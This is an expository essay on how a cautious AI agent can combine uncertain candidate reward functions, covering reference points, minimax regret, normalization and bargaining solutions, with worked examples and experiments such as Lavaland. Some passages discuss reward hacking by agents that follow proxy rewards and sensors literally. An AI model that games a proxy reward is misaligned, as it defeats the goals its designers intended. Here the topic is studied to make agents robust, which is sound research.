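### Choosing the robot's reference point

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. One was the robot's initial state, whose utility they set to zero under every candidate. When the candidates disagree strongly about everything else, the robot stays where it is or tries to. This seems sensible if the robot starts somewhere safe, but less so if it starts on a motorway.

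They also used as a reference point the average features the robot would encounter by following Alice's function on the training map. A robot with this reference point falls back on what it did in training when it is unsure. It can move, since moving towards a target was part of its training, but it treats departures from the familiar mix of terrain as risky.

Their remaining reference point is different for each candidate. It is the logarithm of a sum, over all possible routes, of the exponential of the candidate's reward for the route:

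cᵢ = log Σ exp(uᵢ(x)),

with an integral in place of the sum if the routes form a continuum. Subtracting cᵢ gives the log-probability that a noisy chooser with reward function uᵢ would pick the route, if its probability of choosing a route is proportional to the exponential of the reward. The authors describe this loosely as controlling for the total reward available. A route scores well if it compares well with the alternatives under every candidate.

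In the running example, c is 10.02 for H and 9.05 for V. After subtracting c, the lowest scores are −8.02 for A, −4.02 for B and −8.05 for C, so B wins. The noisy chooser would pick B 1.8% of the time under H and 4.7% under V, while A and C each have about a 0.03% chance of being picked under one of the candidates.

Each value of c is only slightly above its candidate's best score, because a log of summed exponentials is a soft maximum. The size of the gap depends on the unit. If we divide V's numbers by 10, its best score is 0.9 but its c is 1.68. The unit therefore affects both where this reference point lies and how much a loss from it counts.

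### The Lavaland experiment

To test the whole method, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a grid world called Lavaland, with four types of terrain: target, grass, dirt and lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map had 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

In two simple versions, the robot had features that marked the terrain types directly. One tested for side effects by adding lava, which Alice hadn't considered. The other tested for reward hacking with two sensors whose readings matched on every cell in training, but on lava one indicated grass and the other a target. In two harder versions, no feature marked lava, and the robot received only 50 numbers for each cell, whose distribution depended on the terrain. In one of these, Alice's function was a linear formula fitted to 1,000 examples of the safe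 terrains. In the other, it used the output of a terrain classifier.

Robots that inferred candidates and planned for the worst case reliably avoided lava in the simple versions, while robots that followed Alice's function literally often drove into it. The results with the fitted formula were similar. All the methods did much worse with the classifier, which could mistake a lava cell for a target before any reward calculation began.

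Before this experiment, the researchers had compared planning methods on the two simple versions. The average training features worked best as a reference point. The researchers attributed this to the similarity between the training and test maps, since the robot could usually find a route like those available in training even with lava around. They expected the best reference point to depend on the situation. If the new environment is nothing like the old one, there may be no route that resembles the training average, and the advantage could disappear.

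It made a bigger difference whether the planner took the minimum over the whole route or at each step. The first method adds up each candidate's reward over the route and takes the lowest total. The second takes the lowest reward at each step and adds those up. Suppose a route passes through a state that scores like A and then one that scores like C. Its totals are 12 on H and 10 on V, so the first method gives it 10. Its minimums at the two steps are 2 and 1, so the second method gives it 3. A route through two states that score 4 on both candidates gets 8 under either method, so the first method prefers the first route and the second method prefers the second.

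The per-step minimum is more conservative because the worst case can be a different candidate at each step, even though Alice's true goal stays the same. It was still substantially more robust in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspected that this came from their approximate sampling of candidates. With the per-step rule, it's enough if one sampled candidate heavily penalizes lava and another penalizes some other hazard. A minimum over the whole route works well only if a single sampled candidate penalizes all the hazards. If they are right, a better sample might remove the per-step rule's advantage.

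We learn little from the experiment about how much reward the robot loses by being cautious, because a robot that never moved would also never touch lava. The authors acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava if it had seen neither in training. Liampas (2023) calls the general problem blindness to success. His follow-up, *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, measured the lost reward on a 12-by-12 grid, where the robot also learned about the goal by asking questions. One planner used the per-step minimum over 10 or 100 sampled candidates, and another subtracted the variance between candidates from their average. In the maps he shows, both kept close to the starting cell while the robot was still unsure. The cautious robots earned much less reward than they could have until they were almost certain of the goal, when the loss nearly vanished.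 Subtracting the variance once gave the best balance of reward and certainty.

His planners had only an implicit reference point. His rewards are weighted sums of a cell's features, so a cell whose features are all zero scores zero under every candidate. Whoever sets the zero point of each feature therefore chooses, in effect, what the robot treats as safe.

### An expert's performance as the reference

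If there is a person who already does the task, their performance can serve as the reference point. The best-known early version is by Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The apprentice looks for the policy that maximizes

the minimum over weights w of [ value of the policy under w − value of the expert under w ].

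Copying the expert would score 0 under every w, so the best minimum is at least 0. Their apprentice randomizes over deterministic policies, and they use von Neumann's minimax theorem to show that it can always match the expert. The apprentice is therefore at least as good as the expert whatever the true weights are, apart from estimation errors. It is strictly better if some policy beats the expert on every feature.

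Knowing that the weights are never negative matters here. Suppose the designer isn't sure whether speed is good or bad and includes both speed and minus speed as features. Driving either faster or slower than the expert then lowers the score on one of them. Syed and Schapire show that doing this for all features forces the best minimum to be exactly 0, so the apprentice mimics the expert. When the reference point is available to the agent, the agent stays closer to that point the more the candidates disagree about the direction of improvement.

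They tested the method in a driving simulator with one feature each for speed, collisions and staying on the road. The apprentice learned from an expert who always drove fast and ignored collisions, from a bad one who drove slowly and tried to crash, or without an expert.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Apprentice of the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
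| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Apprentice of the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Apprentice without an expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The apprentice improved on both experts, while an earlier algorithm that matched the expert's features reproduced their faults. But the apprentice drove more safely when it learned from the worse expert. The other expert was already at top speed, so slowing down to avoid a crash would have counted as a loss under the candidate that puts all the weight on speed. A reference point that is very good in one respect rules out giving up any of that advantage, even when a person would gladly make the trade.

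For the apprentice without an expert, Syed and Schapire set the expert's value to 0 and maximized the plain minimum. The numbers that encode the features then set the reference point. Speed scored 1/2, 3/4 or 1, while the collision feature scored 0 in contact with another car and 1/2 otherwise. Speed could never score lower than the collision feature, so safety took priority. Lowering the speed scores by 1/2, to 0, 1/4 and 1/2, changes no preference about speed. But medium driving without collisions then has a minimum of 1/4, and fast driving scores higher as long as the car spends less than half its time in contact with other cars.

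### What the expert changes about the worst case

Choosing an expert as the reference changes which candidates count as the worst. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, compared scoring an agent by its own returns with scoring it by its returns minus the demonstrator's. Their agent watches a demonstration, samples reward functions that would explain it, and maximizes a weighted mix of its average score over the whole sample and its average over the worst few per cent. The weight λ ranges from 0, where only the worst few per cent count, to 1, where the agent maximizes the plain average.

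In one experiment by Brown and colleagues, an agent had to cross a grid of white and red cells to reach an exit. The demonstrator had visited only white cells, which suggested that red was worse but not how much worse. They drew 2,000 reward functions and looked at the worst 5%. At λ = 0, the agent that used plain returns took a shortcut through a red cell, while the agent that used returns relative to the demonstrator's avoided every red cell.

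An invented example with two candidates shows why. Under P, a white cell scores −1 and a red cell −10. Under Q, white scores −5 and red −6. The long route has six white cells, and the shortcut has two white cells and one red one. The long route scores −6 under P and −30 under Q, and the shortcut scores −12 and −16. The lowest scores are −30 for the long route and −16 for the shortcut, so the cautious agent takes the shortcut. Q sets both minimums because it penalizes every step heavily. Now suppose the demonstrator took the long route. Relative to that route, the shortcut scores −6 under P and +14 under Q, so its worst case is −6. The long route scores 0 under both, so the agent takes it. Subtracting the demonstrator's score leaves only the difference between the routes under each candidate, so Q's low scores for both routes no longer determine the choice.

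At λ = 1 the two versions agree, since the choice of zeros doesn't change which option has the highest average. Brown and colleagues report that both versions did better than a purely adversarial method and a risk-neutral one, which tended to wander because they were designed to match the demonstrator's features.

An expert reference doesn't confine the agent to imitation. According to *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), the agent hedges by copying the demonstrator where the candidates disagree, and improves on the demonstrator where they agree that some states are good or bad. The paper also shows that the method can use the soft-minimum, which economists call the entropic risk measure, instead of the average over the worst few per cent.

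### Each candidate's own best outcome as the reference

The reference point can differ between candidates. Minimax regret uses the best outcome under each candidate as that candidate's reference point. An outcome's regret under a candidate is how far it scores below that best outcome. The agent picks the outcome whose largest regret over the candidates is smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested the rule without endorsing it, as Regan and Boutilier (2012) note in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*.

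H's best score is 10 and V's is 9. The regrets for A, B and C are 8, 4 and 0 under H, and 0, 3 and 8 under V. The largest regrets are 8, 4 and 8, so the rule picks B. This is the same as setting each candidate's zero at its own best score and aggregating by the minimum, since the largest regret is then the lowest score with its sign reversed.

If the chosen policy's largest regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ, whichever candidate is right. Regan and Boutilier also like that regret counts only avoidable losses against a policy. This is why regret helped with the low-reward mazes.

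They tested minimax regret on agents that could ask a user about an uncertain reward function. The user had given a range for the reward of each action in each state, and each question asked whether a particular reward was above the middle of its range. On 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, choosing policies and questions by minimax regret found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. Its policies lost much less, compared with the true optimum, than policies that maximized the worst-case value. In a larger problem about allocating computing resources, with 900 states and actions to ask about, the regret method asked about only 12% of them, compared with 68% for the worst-case method, and its loss was almost zero after 200 questions.

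Part of this advantage comes from measuring loss compared with the optimum, which is what the regret method is designed to limit. Somewhat surprisingly, the regret method also overtook the worst-case method on worst-case value after the first few questions, because its questions were better. In all these tests the candidates were different guesses about one reward function on one scale, so Regan and Boutilier never had to compare a unit of happiness with a unit of video.

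Regret takes more computation because the agent can't break the problem into separate steps. Doing so would let an adversary choose a different reward function at every step, which Regan and Boutilier consider too much power. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allowed this in Lavaland because it made their planner more robust.

Another problem is that each candidate's zero now depends on the option set. Suppose the system could also build a video farm, D, that scores 20 on V and −10 on H. V's best score rises from 9 to 20. The regrets for A, B, C and D are now 11, 14, 19 and 0 under V, and 8, 4, 0 and 20 under H. Their largest regrets are 11, 14, 19 and 20, so the agent switches from B to A. Nobody wants D, and the agent doesn't choose it, but its availability has made A look better than B. Zeros set by switching the system off wouldn't move, because adding D doesn't change what happens when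 the system is off.

### Changing the unit after fixing the zero

Multiplying V by 10 made C win with the original low zeros. If V's zero is at its own best outcome, its scores become 0, −30 and −80, and the same change of unit has the opposite effect:

| Zeros | Unit of V | Lowest score of A | Lowest score of B | Lowest score of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below all scores | Original | 2 | 6 | 1 | B |
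| Below all scores | V × 10 | 2 | 6 | 10 | C |
| At each candidate's best | Original | −8 | −4 | −8 | B |
| At each candidate's best | V × 10 | −8 | −30 | −80 | A |

When zero is set at each function's best value, V's larger numbers make its scores more negative. V then sets the minimum wherever it falls short of its best, and the agent picks A, V's best option. Multiplying a safety objective by 10 therefore strengthens it in a system that minimizes regret but weakens it in one that counts up from zero, so copying the multiplier from one system to the other reverses its effect.

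A reference point in the middle of the scores produces both effects at once, as happened with the soft-minimum when V's zero was at 5. If H's zero is also at 5, the agent picks B in either unit, because B is the only outcome better than the reference point under both candidates.

Using regret doesn't make the result less sensitive to the choice of unit. B wins under regret if we multiply V by anything between 1/2 and 8/3, a narrower range than the 1/3 to 6 we get with the original zeros. A largest regret of 4 guarantees that we lose at most 4 units of H or 4 units of V, but the rule doesn't ensure that those losses are equally bad.

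The algebra shows why no reference point can settle this. If someone replaces u by a · u + b, the score relative to r becomes

(a · u(x) + b) − (a · u(r) + b) = a · (u(x) − u(r)).

Fixing the zero removes the constant b but not the factor a. The chosen option therefore still depends on the unit, except in special cases, such as when the reference is Pareto-optimal and so wins whatever the unit.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, handle this factor explicitly by giving all candidate reward functions the same average under a reference policy, which fixes the zeros, and the same standard deviation, which fixes the units. The candidates are all the reward functions whose correlation with a known proxy reward, over the situations that the reference policy visits, has a given value. Multiplying a reward function by any positive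 constant leaves its correlation unchanged, so correlation alone would admit arbitrarily scaled-up copies of every candidate. A policy that fell slightly short of the reference on one candidate would then fall arbitrarily far short on the copies, and its worst case would be unbounded.

They prove that the values of the average and the standard deviation don't affect which policy is best, as long as all the candidates share them. In tests that included traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-sugar management, their policies had better worst-case returns than those from an earlier method that optimizes the proxy and penalizes departures from the reference policy. But they calculated those worst cases with the same standard deviation for every candidate, so the comparison assumes their choice of unit.

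## Fixing unit and zero from the best and worst outcomes

A single reference point fixes a candidate's zero but leaves its unit free. Two reference points fix both. Range normalization uses each candidate's own extremes, scoring its worst available outcome 0, its best 1, and everything else in proportion:

ũ(x) = (u(x) − m)/(M − m),

where m and M are the lowest and highest values that u gives to anything in the option set. If someone replaces u by a · u + b, the constant b cancels in the numerator and again in the denominator, and the factor a cancels between them. Rewriting a candidate in other numbers therefore can't change the choice.

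In the running example, H's scores of 2, 6 and 10 for A, B and C become 0, 0.5 and 1, and V's scores of 9, 6 and 1 become 1, 0.625 and 0. Each option's lower score is then 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, so B wins whether V is measured in videos, minutes or frames.

An agent that takes expected scores before taking the minimum can do better with a lottery. Suppose it picks B with probability p and C otherwise. The expected score is 1 − 0.5p on H and 0.625p on V. Both equal 0.556 when p = 8/9, and no lottery over A, B and C has a higher minimum.

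The rule replaces the arbitrary units with the assumption that the step from the worst available outcome to the best matters equally under every candidate. Here, it treats the gain in happiness from A to C as equal to the gain in video from C to A. The size of the step depends on which outcomes are available. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed the same assumption for comparing moral theories.

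### An outcome that nobody wants

Suppose the system also has a setting D, where people suffer terribly and there are no videos, that scores −70 on H and 0 on V. D is worse than A, B and C on both candidates, so no sensible rule would choose it, but it is now the worst available outcome for both.

| Outcome | H, V without D | Lowest | H, V with D | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 | 0 | 0.9, 1 | 0.9 |
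| B | 0.5, 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.95, 0.667 | 0.667 |
| C | 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0.111 | 0.111 |
| D | – | – | 0, 0 | 0 |

The agent now picks A, the outcome with the most videos and the least happiness of the original three. H's range has grown from 8 points to 80, while V's has grown only from 8 to 9. The difference in happiness between A and C used to span the whole scale and now spans a tenth of it. If the agent can randomize, it switches from its mixture of B and C to one with about 74% on A and 26% on B.

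D doesn't have to be this extreme for A to win. If D scores 0 on V, any H score below −14 is enough. If D instead scores 0 on H and −70 on V, C wins.

Under a minimum, adding a new worst outcome raises a candidate's scores for all other outcomes, so its score is less often the lowest and it has less influence. Adding a new best outcome lowers its scores for the others and gives it more influence. Under an average, either change reduces the candidate's influence by shrinking its unit. So under a minimum, a possible disaster reduces the influence of a candidate that assigns it an especially low utility, even when the disaster is bad under every candidate.

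The economist Kenneth Arrow called the rule that adds up people's 0–1 scores "extremely unsatisfactory" because dominated alternatives can affect it, as Gonczarowski and Segev (2024) report in *Quantifying Inefficiency*. Gonczarowski and Segev instead measure each person's range over the Pareto frontier, the set of Pareto-optimal outcomes and lotteries. They derive this unit from six axioms for a measure of social inefficiency. That measure averages people's losses, but an agent could use the same unit with a minimum. D isn't on the frontier, so H's range would stay at 8 and B would still win.

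This protection is easy to lose. If D scored 10 on V, one point more than A, it would be on the frontier. H's range would be 80 again and V's would be 9. The lowest normalized scores would be 0.889 for A and 0.556 for B, so the agent would pick A.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution

Bargaining theorists have a similar rule for dividing the gains from an agreement, called the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. *An impossibility result concerning n-person bargaining games* (Roth, 1979) traces it to Howard Raiffa, who studied in 1953 how an impartial arbiter might settle disputes. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) shows that, for two parties, it is the only rule that satisfies a set of four axioms.

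Each party i gets a utility of dᵢ if talks fail. Its ideal value Mᵢ is the most it could get from any agreement that leaves nobody worse off than if talks fail. The solution is the Pareto-optimal agreement x at which

(x₁ − d₁)/(M₁ − d₁) = (x₂ − d₂)/(M₂ − d₂),

so each party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain. When two parties can randomize, this is also the agreement with the highest minimum fraction. The rule is therefore minimum aggregation with the disagreement point at 0 and each party's best feasible outcome at 1. If we treat H and V as the parties and put the disagreement point at their worst scores, 2 and 1, the solution is the lottery with 8/9 on B.

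The axioms are:

- Pareto optimality: no other agreement is better for one party without being worse for the other.
- Symmetry: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they get the same utility.
- Invariance: changing a party's unit or zero doesn't change the agreement.
- Restricted monotonicity: if more agreements become possible while the disagreement point and the ideal values stay the same, neither party ends up with less.

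John Nash's earlier solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains, which is equivalent to the sum-of-logarithms rule with the zeros at the disagreement point. It satisfies all of these axioms except restricted monotonicity. Instead, it satisfies the condition that removing agreements the parties didn't choose doesn't change the outcome.

For example, suppose that both parties get 0 if talks fail, and that they can reach (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75), (1, 0) or any mixture of these. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both (0.75, 0.75). If (1, 0.7) also becomes possible, it becomes the Nash solution, because the product of its payoffs is 0.7, compared with about 0.56 for (0.75, 0.75). The second party drops from 0.75 to 0.7 even though the parties have only gained options. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution now gives both parties about 0.77. For an agent with two candidate goals, monotonicity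 means that new abilities can't make the result worse on either candidate, as long as they don't change the best achievable score on each.

A disagreement point also protects the choice from D. Suppose again that without the system people would be at 2 on H and V would be 0. D leaves people far below that level, so it doesn't count towards any ideal value, and adding it changes nothing. The video farm that changed the choice under minimax regret, with 20 on V and −10 on H, can count towards an ideal value only through lotteries that keep H at 2 or above. The best of these for V is a one-in-four chance of the farm and otherwise B, which gives 9.5 on V, so V's ideal value rises from 9 to 9.5 instead of to 20.

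### Three or more parties

Roth proved that with three or more parties, no solution can be Pareto-optimal, symmetric and monotonic in this sense. Suppose three parties get 0 if talks fail, and can otherwise reach only (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and mixtures of these with each other and with failure. Every Pareto-optimal agreement gives the third party 1. Now add every agreement in which nobody gets more than 1 and the total is at most 2. The parties are now interchangeable, so a symmetric and Pareto-optimal solution must give each of them 2/3. The third party's utility falls from 1 to 2/3, although everyone's ideal value is still 1.

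The equal-fractions rule fails even before the new agreements become available, because all three parties get the same fraction only at (0, 0, 0), which leaves them with nothing. Maximizing the minimum fraction doesn't require equality, so it gives (1/2, 1/2, 1), which is Pareto-optimal. But once the new agreements are available, it gives each party 2/3 instead. A cautious agent with three candidate utility functions can therefore gain options and end up with a result that is worse according to one of the candidates.

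Imai's *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (1983) extended the solution to any number of parties by requiring monotonicity only on what he calls comparable domains. His rule raises the lowest fraction as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. It also excludes winners that are only weakly Pareto-optimal, which a plain minimum can produce.

### Relative egalitarianism

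Bargaining theory picks one agreement, while Sprumont (2012), in *On relative egalitarianism*, gives axioms for ranking every outcome. His rule puts each person's utility on a 0–1 scale over the acceptable outcomes and lotteries, and ranks these by their lowest score, using the second-lowest score to break ties, and so on. He proves that it is the only rule that satisfies five conditions:

- Pareto principle: if everyone finds one outcome at least as good as another, it ranks at least as high, and strictly higher if someone prefers it.
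- Anonymity: it doesn't matter who holds which preferences.
- Separability: people who are indifferent between two outcomes don't affect how those two rank.
- Preference for compromise: suppose some people prefer a to b and the rest prefer b to a. If everyone finds c better than their less preferred of the two, and no better than their favourite, then c ranks at least as high as the lower-ranked of a and b.
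- Independence of inessential expansions: adding outcomes that don't change anyone's best or worst doesn't change how the old outcomes rank.

Even without separability, the other four conditions imply that an outcome with a higher minimum ranks higher.

The minimum comes mainly from an axiom called preference for compromise, which is a strong condition. Suppose a gives two people 1 and 0, b gives them 0 and 1, and c gives each of them 0.01. The axiom requires c to rank at least as high as one of the others, even though switching to either would give one person 0.99 more. Relative utilitarianism, which adds up the 0–1 scores, gives totals of 1, 1 and 0.02, so it ranks c last. Someone who thinks c is a bad compromise has a reason to reject the axiom, and probably the minimum too.

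The 0–1 scale comes from independence of inessential expansions. Without this condition, other scales are possible, such as scoring an outcome by the share of all lotteries that a person doesn't prefer to it. Sprumont finds no compelling ethical reason for the condition. He calls its restriction to outcomes within everyone's existing range "somewhat ad hoc" and defends it mainly as convenient. His theorem therefore supports the minimum better than it supports the way the unit is set.

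Sprumont argues that new options should sometimes change how old ones rank. If two people have opposite preferences between a and b, fairness gives no reason to favour either option. But if a third option c is added, and one person ranks the three a, b, c while the other ranks them c, b, a, then b becomes a compromise and should rank above a. This argument doesn't justify the switch to A when D was added, because both candidates put D last, so nothing can be a compromise between D and another outcome. Sprumont's rule makes the switch anyway, because D changes each candidate's worst outcome. He considers only ethically acceptable outcomes, which might exclude D, but an agent that doesn't know what is right can't always apply that test.

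Anonymity is a requirement of impartiality between people. Between candidate goals, it only restates that a hard minimum ignores how probable each one is.

### Ideal and nadir points in engineering

Engineers use the same normalization in Chebyshev scalarization (also spelled Tchebycheff), the method that minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. The ideal point collects the best value of each objective. The nadir point collects the worst value that each objective takes among the Pareto-optimal solutions. Dividing each shortfall by the distance between the two gives

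sᵢ(x) = (zᵢ − uᵢ(x))/(zᵢ − nᵢ),

where zᵢ is the ideal value and nᵢ the nadir value. If the nadir is also the worst available value, sᵢ is 1 minus the range-normalized score. With equal weights, the method then makes the same choice as the range-normalized minimum. In the running example, the largest shortfalls are 1, 0.5 and 1, so it picks B.

The smooth form replaces the largest shortfall with (1/b) · log Σᵢ exp(b · sᵢ(x)). For equally weighted candidates, this equals a constant minus the soft-minimum of the normalized scores. Normalizing also makes the sharpness b easier to interpret. On a 0–1 scale with two equally weighted candidates, a soft-minimum with b = 10 is never more than 0.07 above the hard minimum, whatever the candidates' original units. This soft-minimum gives 0.54 for B and 0.07 for A and C.

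After D is added, with the worst outcome overall as the zero, the same soft-minimum gives 0.94 for A and 0.73 for B. One point of H shrinks from 1/8 to 1/80 on the normalized scale, so if b stays at 10, the agent's soft-minimum is effectively one-tenth as sharp for losses of happiness.

Decision analysts call it a rank reversal when adding or removing one option makes two others change places. Dominated options can't cause one if the nadir is exact, since the nadir depends only on the frontier. But an optimizer seldom has the whole frontier in advance. If it estimates the ideal and nadir points from the solutions found so far, one new extreme solution can reorder the others partway through the search. Fixing both points before comparing any options prevents this, but requires choosing which outcomes to take them from.

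### Which outcomes count

The option set could include only what the agent can choose now, or everything anyone can conceive of. Peitler and Schlag's *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2024) uses an example from Pearce to show what is lost by considering only the current options. Four kindergarten children would get 1,001 toys each under x and 1,000 under y. A fifth child has a fatal illness, which y would cure and x would not.

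If x and y are the only options, range normalization gives every child a 1 for one option and a 0 for the other. Both options have a minimum of 0, so they tie. The same happens in any choice between two options on which the candidates disagree. The normalized scores don't distinguish losing a toy from dying. Suppose the range also includes, for each of the first four children, a conceivable outcome in which that child dies. Those children's scores for y rise to nearly 1, because losing a toy matters very little compared with dying. The minimum for y is then close to 1, while the minimum for x is still 0.

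Peitler and Schlag derive two rules from Arrow's axioms, both of which add up normalized utilities. If the ranking may depend on which outcomes are feasible, but not on preferences about infeasible ones, each person's best and worst outcomes are taken from the feasible set. If it may depend on preferences about infeasible outcomes, but not on which outcomes are feasible, they are taken from the full set of possible outcomes. Peitler and Schlag recommend the feasible set for bargaining, where a fair share depends on what the parties can achieve, and the full set for policymaking, where a government often decides one yes-or-no question after another and needs its decisions to be consistent. They warn that a planner who could tailor the context to each case could justify almost any choice.

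Sometimes the full set has natural limits. In one of Peitler and Schlag's examples, a monopolist with no production costs can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. Separate prices give the students a surplus (what the product is worth to them minus what they pay) of $10,000 and the adults $61,250. The single price gives them $2,500 and $80,000, a higher total. Peitler and Schlag give each group a score of 1 when the price equals cost and 0 when the price is so high that nobody buys. Moving to the single price then lowers the students' score from 0.25 to 0.06 and raises the adults' from 0.25 to 0.33. Separate prices therefore have the higher minimum score and, if the groups are of equal size, the higher sum. Happiness and suffering have no such obvious limits, and one can always imagine something worse than D.

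Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which reports work with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, takes an intermediate position. Their option set contains all the policies the agent could follow, each scored by its expected utility, so a disaster counts only to the extent that the agent could bring it about. If the worst policy for H had a 10% chance of D and otherwise led to A, H's lowest expected score would be −5.2 and B would still win. Armstrong calls range normalization the "dumbsest" of the methods they compared, but it had the best formal properties. For instance, adding an exact copy of a policy can't change the best or worst score, though it can change an average or a variance.

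A commenter on that essay objects that the agent's behaviour still depends on policies it would never follow, and proposes giving an extra dollar the same value under every theory instead. Armstrong replies that this method reflects only a theory's local properties, while the range reflects its global ones. The commenter answers that most real decisions are about local changes. Another commenter notes that an agent often can't enumerate all its possible policies.

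### Candidates without limits or with almost no preferences

A candidate may have no best outcome. If V counts videos and the agent can always make more, V's best value M has no upper limit. As M grows, the normalized V scores of A, B and C all approach 0. If H's range stays the same, B still has the highest minimum, because A scores 0 on H and C scores 0 on V. But the best lottery over the three puts nearly all its weight on A, the outcome with the most videos. If H has no worst outcome, its scores all approach 1 and it stops affecting the choice. Bargaining theorists avoid the problem by assuming that the set of attainable utilities is bounded and includes its limits, so every party has a best result. A real agent has finite resources, but its ranges may depend on a guess about how many it could ever control.

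Candidates that are nearly indifferent between outcomes cause the reverse problem, because normalization stretches their tiny differences to fill the scale. Suppose a third candidate, W, assigns utility 5.001 to A and C and 5 to B. Its normalized scores for A, B and C are 1, 0 and 1. The best lottery now puts 47% on B instead of 89%, with 29% on C and 24% on A. If W had assigned exactly 5 to all three outcomes, there would be no range to divide by, and the agent would need a special rule. Armstrong leaves such candidates out. Sprumont gives them a score of 1 for every outcome, so they never set the minimum. Peitler and Schlag give them a score of 0 for every outcome, which is harmless in a sum but would make all outcomes tie at 0 in a minimum.

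Leaving out candidates with small ranges wouldn't solve this, because "small" depends on the unit. Multiplying W's numbers by 1,000 turns its range of 0.001 into 1. W's differences are small only relative to a wider range, such as the range over all conceivable outcomes. Widening the option set fixed the comparison between toys and a child's life, but it also adds disasters like D.

### Letting the worst case set the unit

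In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, Armstrong describes the unit as the amount of utility you would give up to take control of a decision away from a nemesis who wants to make things as bad as possible for you. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he doubts that the dystopia this nemesis would create should matter, and worries that counting it opens a utility function to extortion.

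In the running example, a video company could get A by adding D to the system's settings, without anyone ever having to use D. Ordinary extortion works because the victim gives something up to avoid a threat, but here the company doesn't have to threaten anything, because D's availability alone reduces H's influence.

Using a disagreement point as the zero keeps D from setting it, but the disagreement point can itself be manipulated. If the company can arrange for people to fall to −70 on H whenever the system is switched off, the normalized scores of A, B and C match those in the table with D, and the agent again picks A. Parties who report their own utilities can also gain by misstating them.

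A commenter on the willingness-to-pay essay suggests putting the zero at a low percentile of randomly sampled actions, such as the 10th, instead of at the worst action. D would then have an effect only if enough of the sampled actions led to something like it. Armstrong prefers to replace the worst policy with the average over random policies, because he sees an agent's job as moving the world from a random result to the best one. With either choice, the scale depends on how likely each policy is to be sampled.

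## Fixing unit and zero from a distribution of outcomes

Range normalization takes a candidate's scale from its two most extreme outcomes, so adding one setting that nobody would use can change the choice. Other methods take the scale from the whole option set. They need a probability distribution over the outcomes or policies in it, and they treat a candidate's score for a randomly drawn outcome as a random quantity with some average μ. Three rules of this kind are:

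- Variance normalization sets the variance, the average squared distance from μ, to 1. In practice this means dividing the scores by the standard deviation σ, the square root of the variance.
- Mean-difference normalization sets the average gap between two independently drawn outcomes to 1.
- Mean-to-maximum normalization sets the gap between μ and the best outcome to 1.

These rules fix the unit, which is all that a weighted average needs. A minimum needs a zero as well, and the obvious one is μ. Combined with variance normalization, this gives what statisticians call the standard score or z-score:

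z(x) = (u(x) − μ)/σ.

Replacing u by a · u + b changes μ to a · μ + b and σ to a · σ, so a and b cancel.

In the running example, with equal weight on A, B and C, H has an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 3.27, and V has an average of 5.33 and a standard deviation of 3.30. Each option's lowest standard score is −1.22 for A, 0 for B and −1.31 for C, so B wins. B also wins under the other two rules if the zero is at the average.

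Normalizing over a distribution limits the effect of a disaster like D, which scores −70 on H and 0 on V and made range normalization pick A. With standard scores and equal weight on all four outcomes, B still beats A, 0.54 to 0.45. If D has a probability of only 1%, B wins however low D scores on H. But if D has equal weight and scores −700 on H, A wins.

Another advantage, noted in the book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) by MacAskill, Ord and Krister Bykvist, is that a candidate without a best or worst outcome can still have a finite variance if extreme scores are rare enough. For example, a candidate that scores k with probability 1/2ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, has no highest score, but its average and variance are both 2. If the scores are instead 2, 4, 8 and so on, with the same probabilities, the average is infinite and the method fails.

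### Who chooses the distribution

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, propose setting the scale with the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the probabilities she would assign before seeing any evidence. If she used her current beliefs instead, the scale would shift as she learned. She could then face a choice where she should pick A although she knows that, having picked it, she would wish she had picked B. The paper leaves open the old dispute over whether anything constrains a fundamental prior.

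They also take the variance within each decision and average it over all the decisions she might face, a version they call broad. The narrow version normalizes separately within each decision. They show that it can go round in circles. Suppose she has credence (degree of belief) 0.4 in theory R, 0.3 in S and 0.3 in T, and the theories score three options like this:

| Option | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|
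| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two options are available, a narrow method can take into account only which one each theory prefers. It therefore chooses B over A (0.7 to 0.3), C over B (0.7 to 0.3) and A over C (0.6 to 0.4). It also can't represent a decision as mattering more to one theory than to another, such as a lie that is trivial for a utilitarian and grave for a Kantian.

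*Moral Uncertainty*, which came out in the same year and shares two authors with the article, tentatively prefers the narrow version. Its main practical reason is that people can survey the options in front of them, but nobody knows where an option ranks among all possible options. The article concedes this, but replies that it is describing which choice is correct, not how to work it out. The narrow version has a simpler defect when used with a minimum. With two equally weighted options, every theory gives one of them +1 and the other −1, so the options tie whenever any two theories disagree. All three pairwise choices in the circle above therefore become ties.

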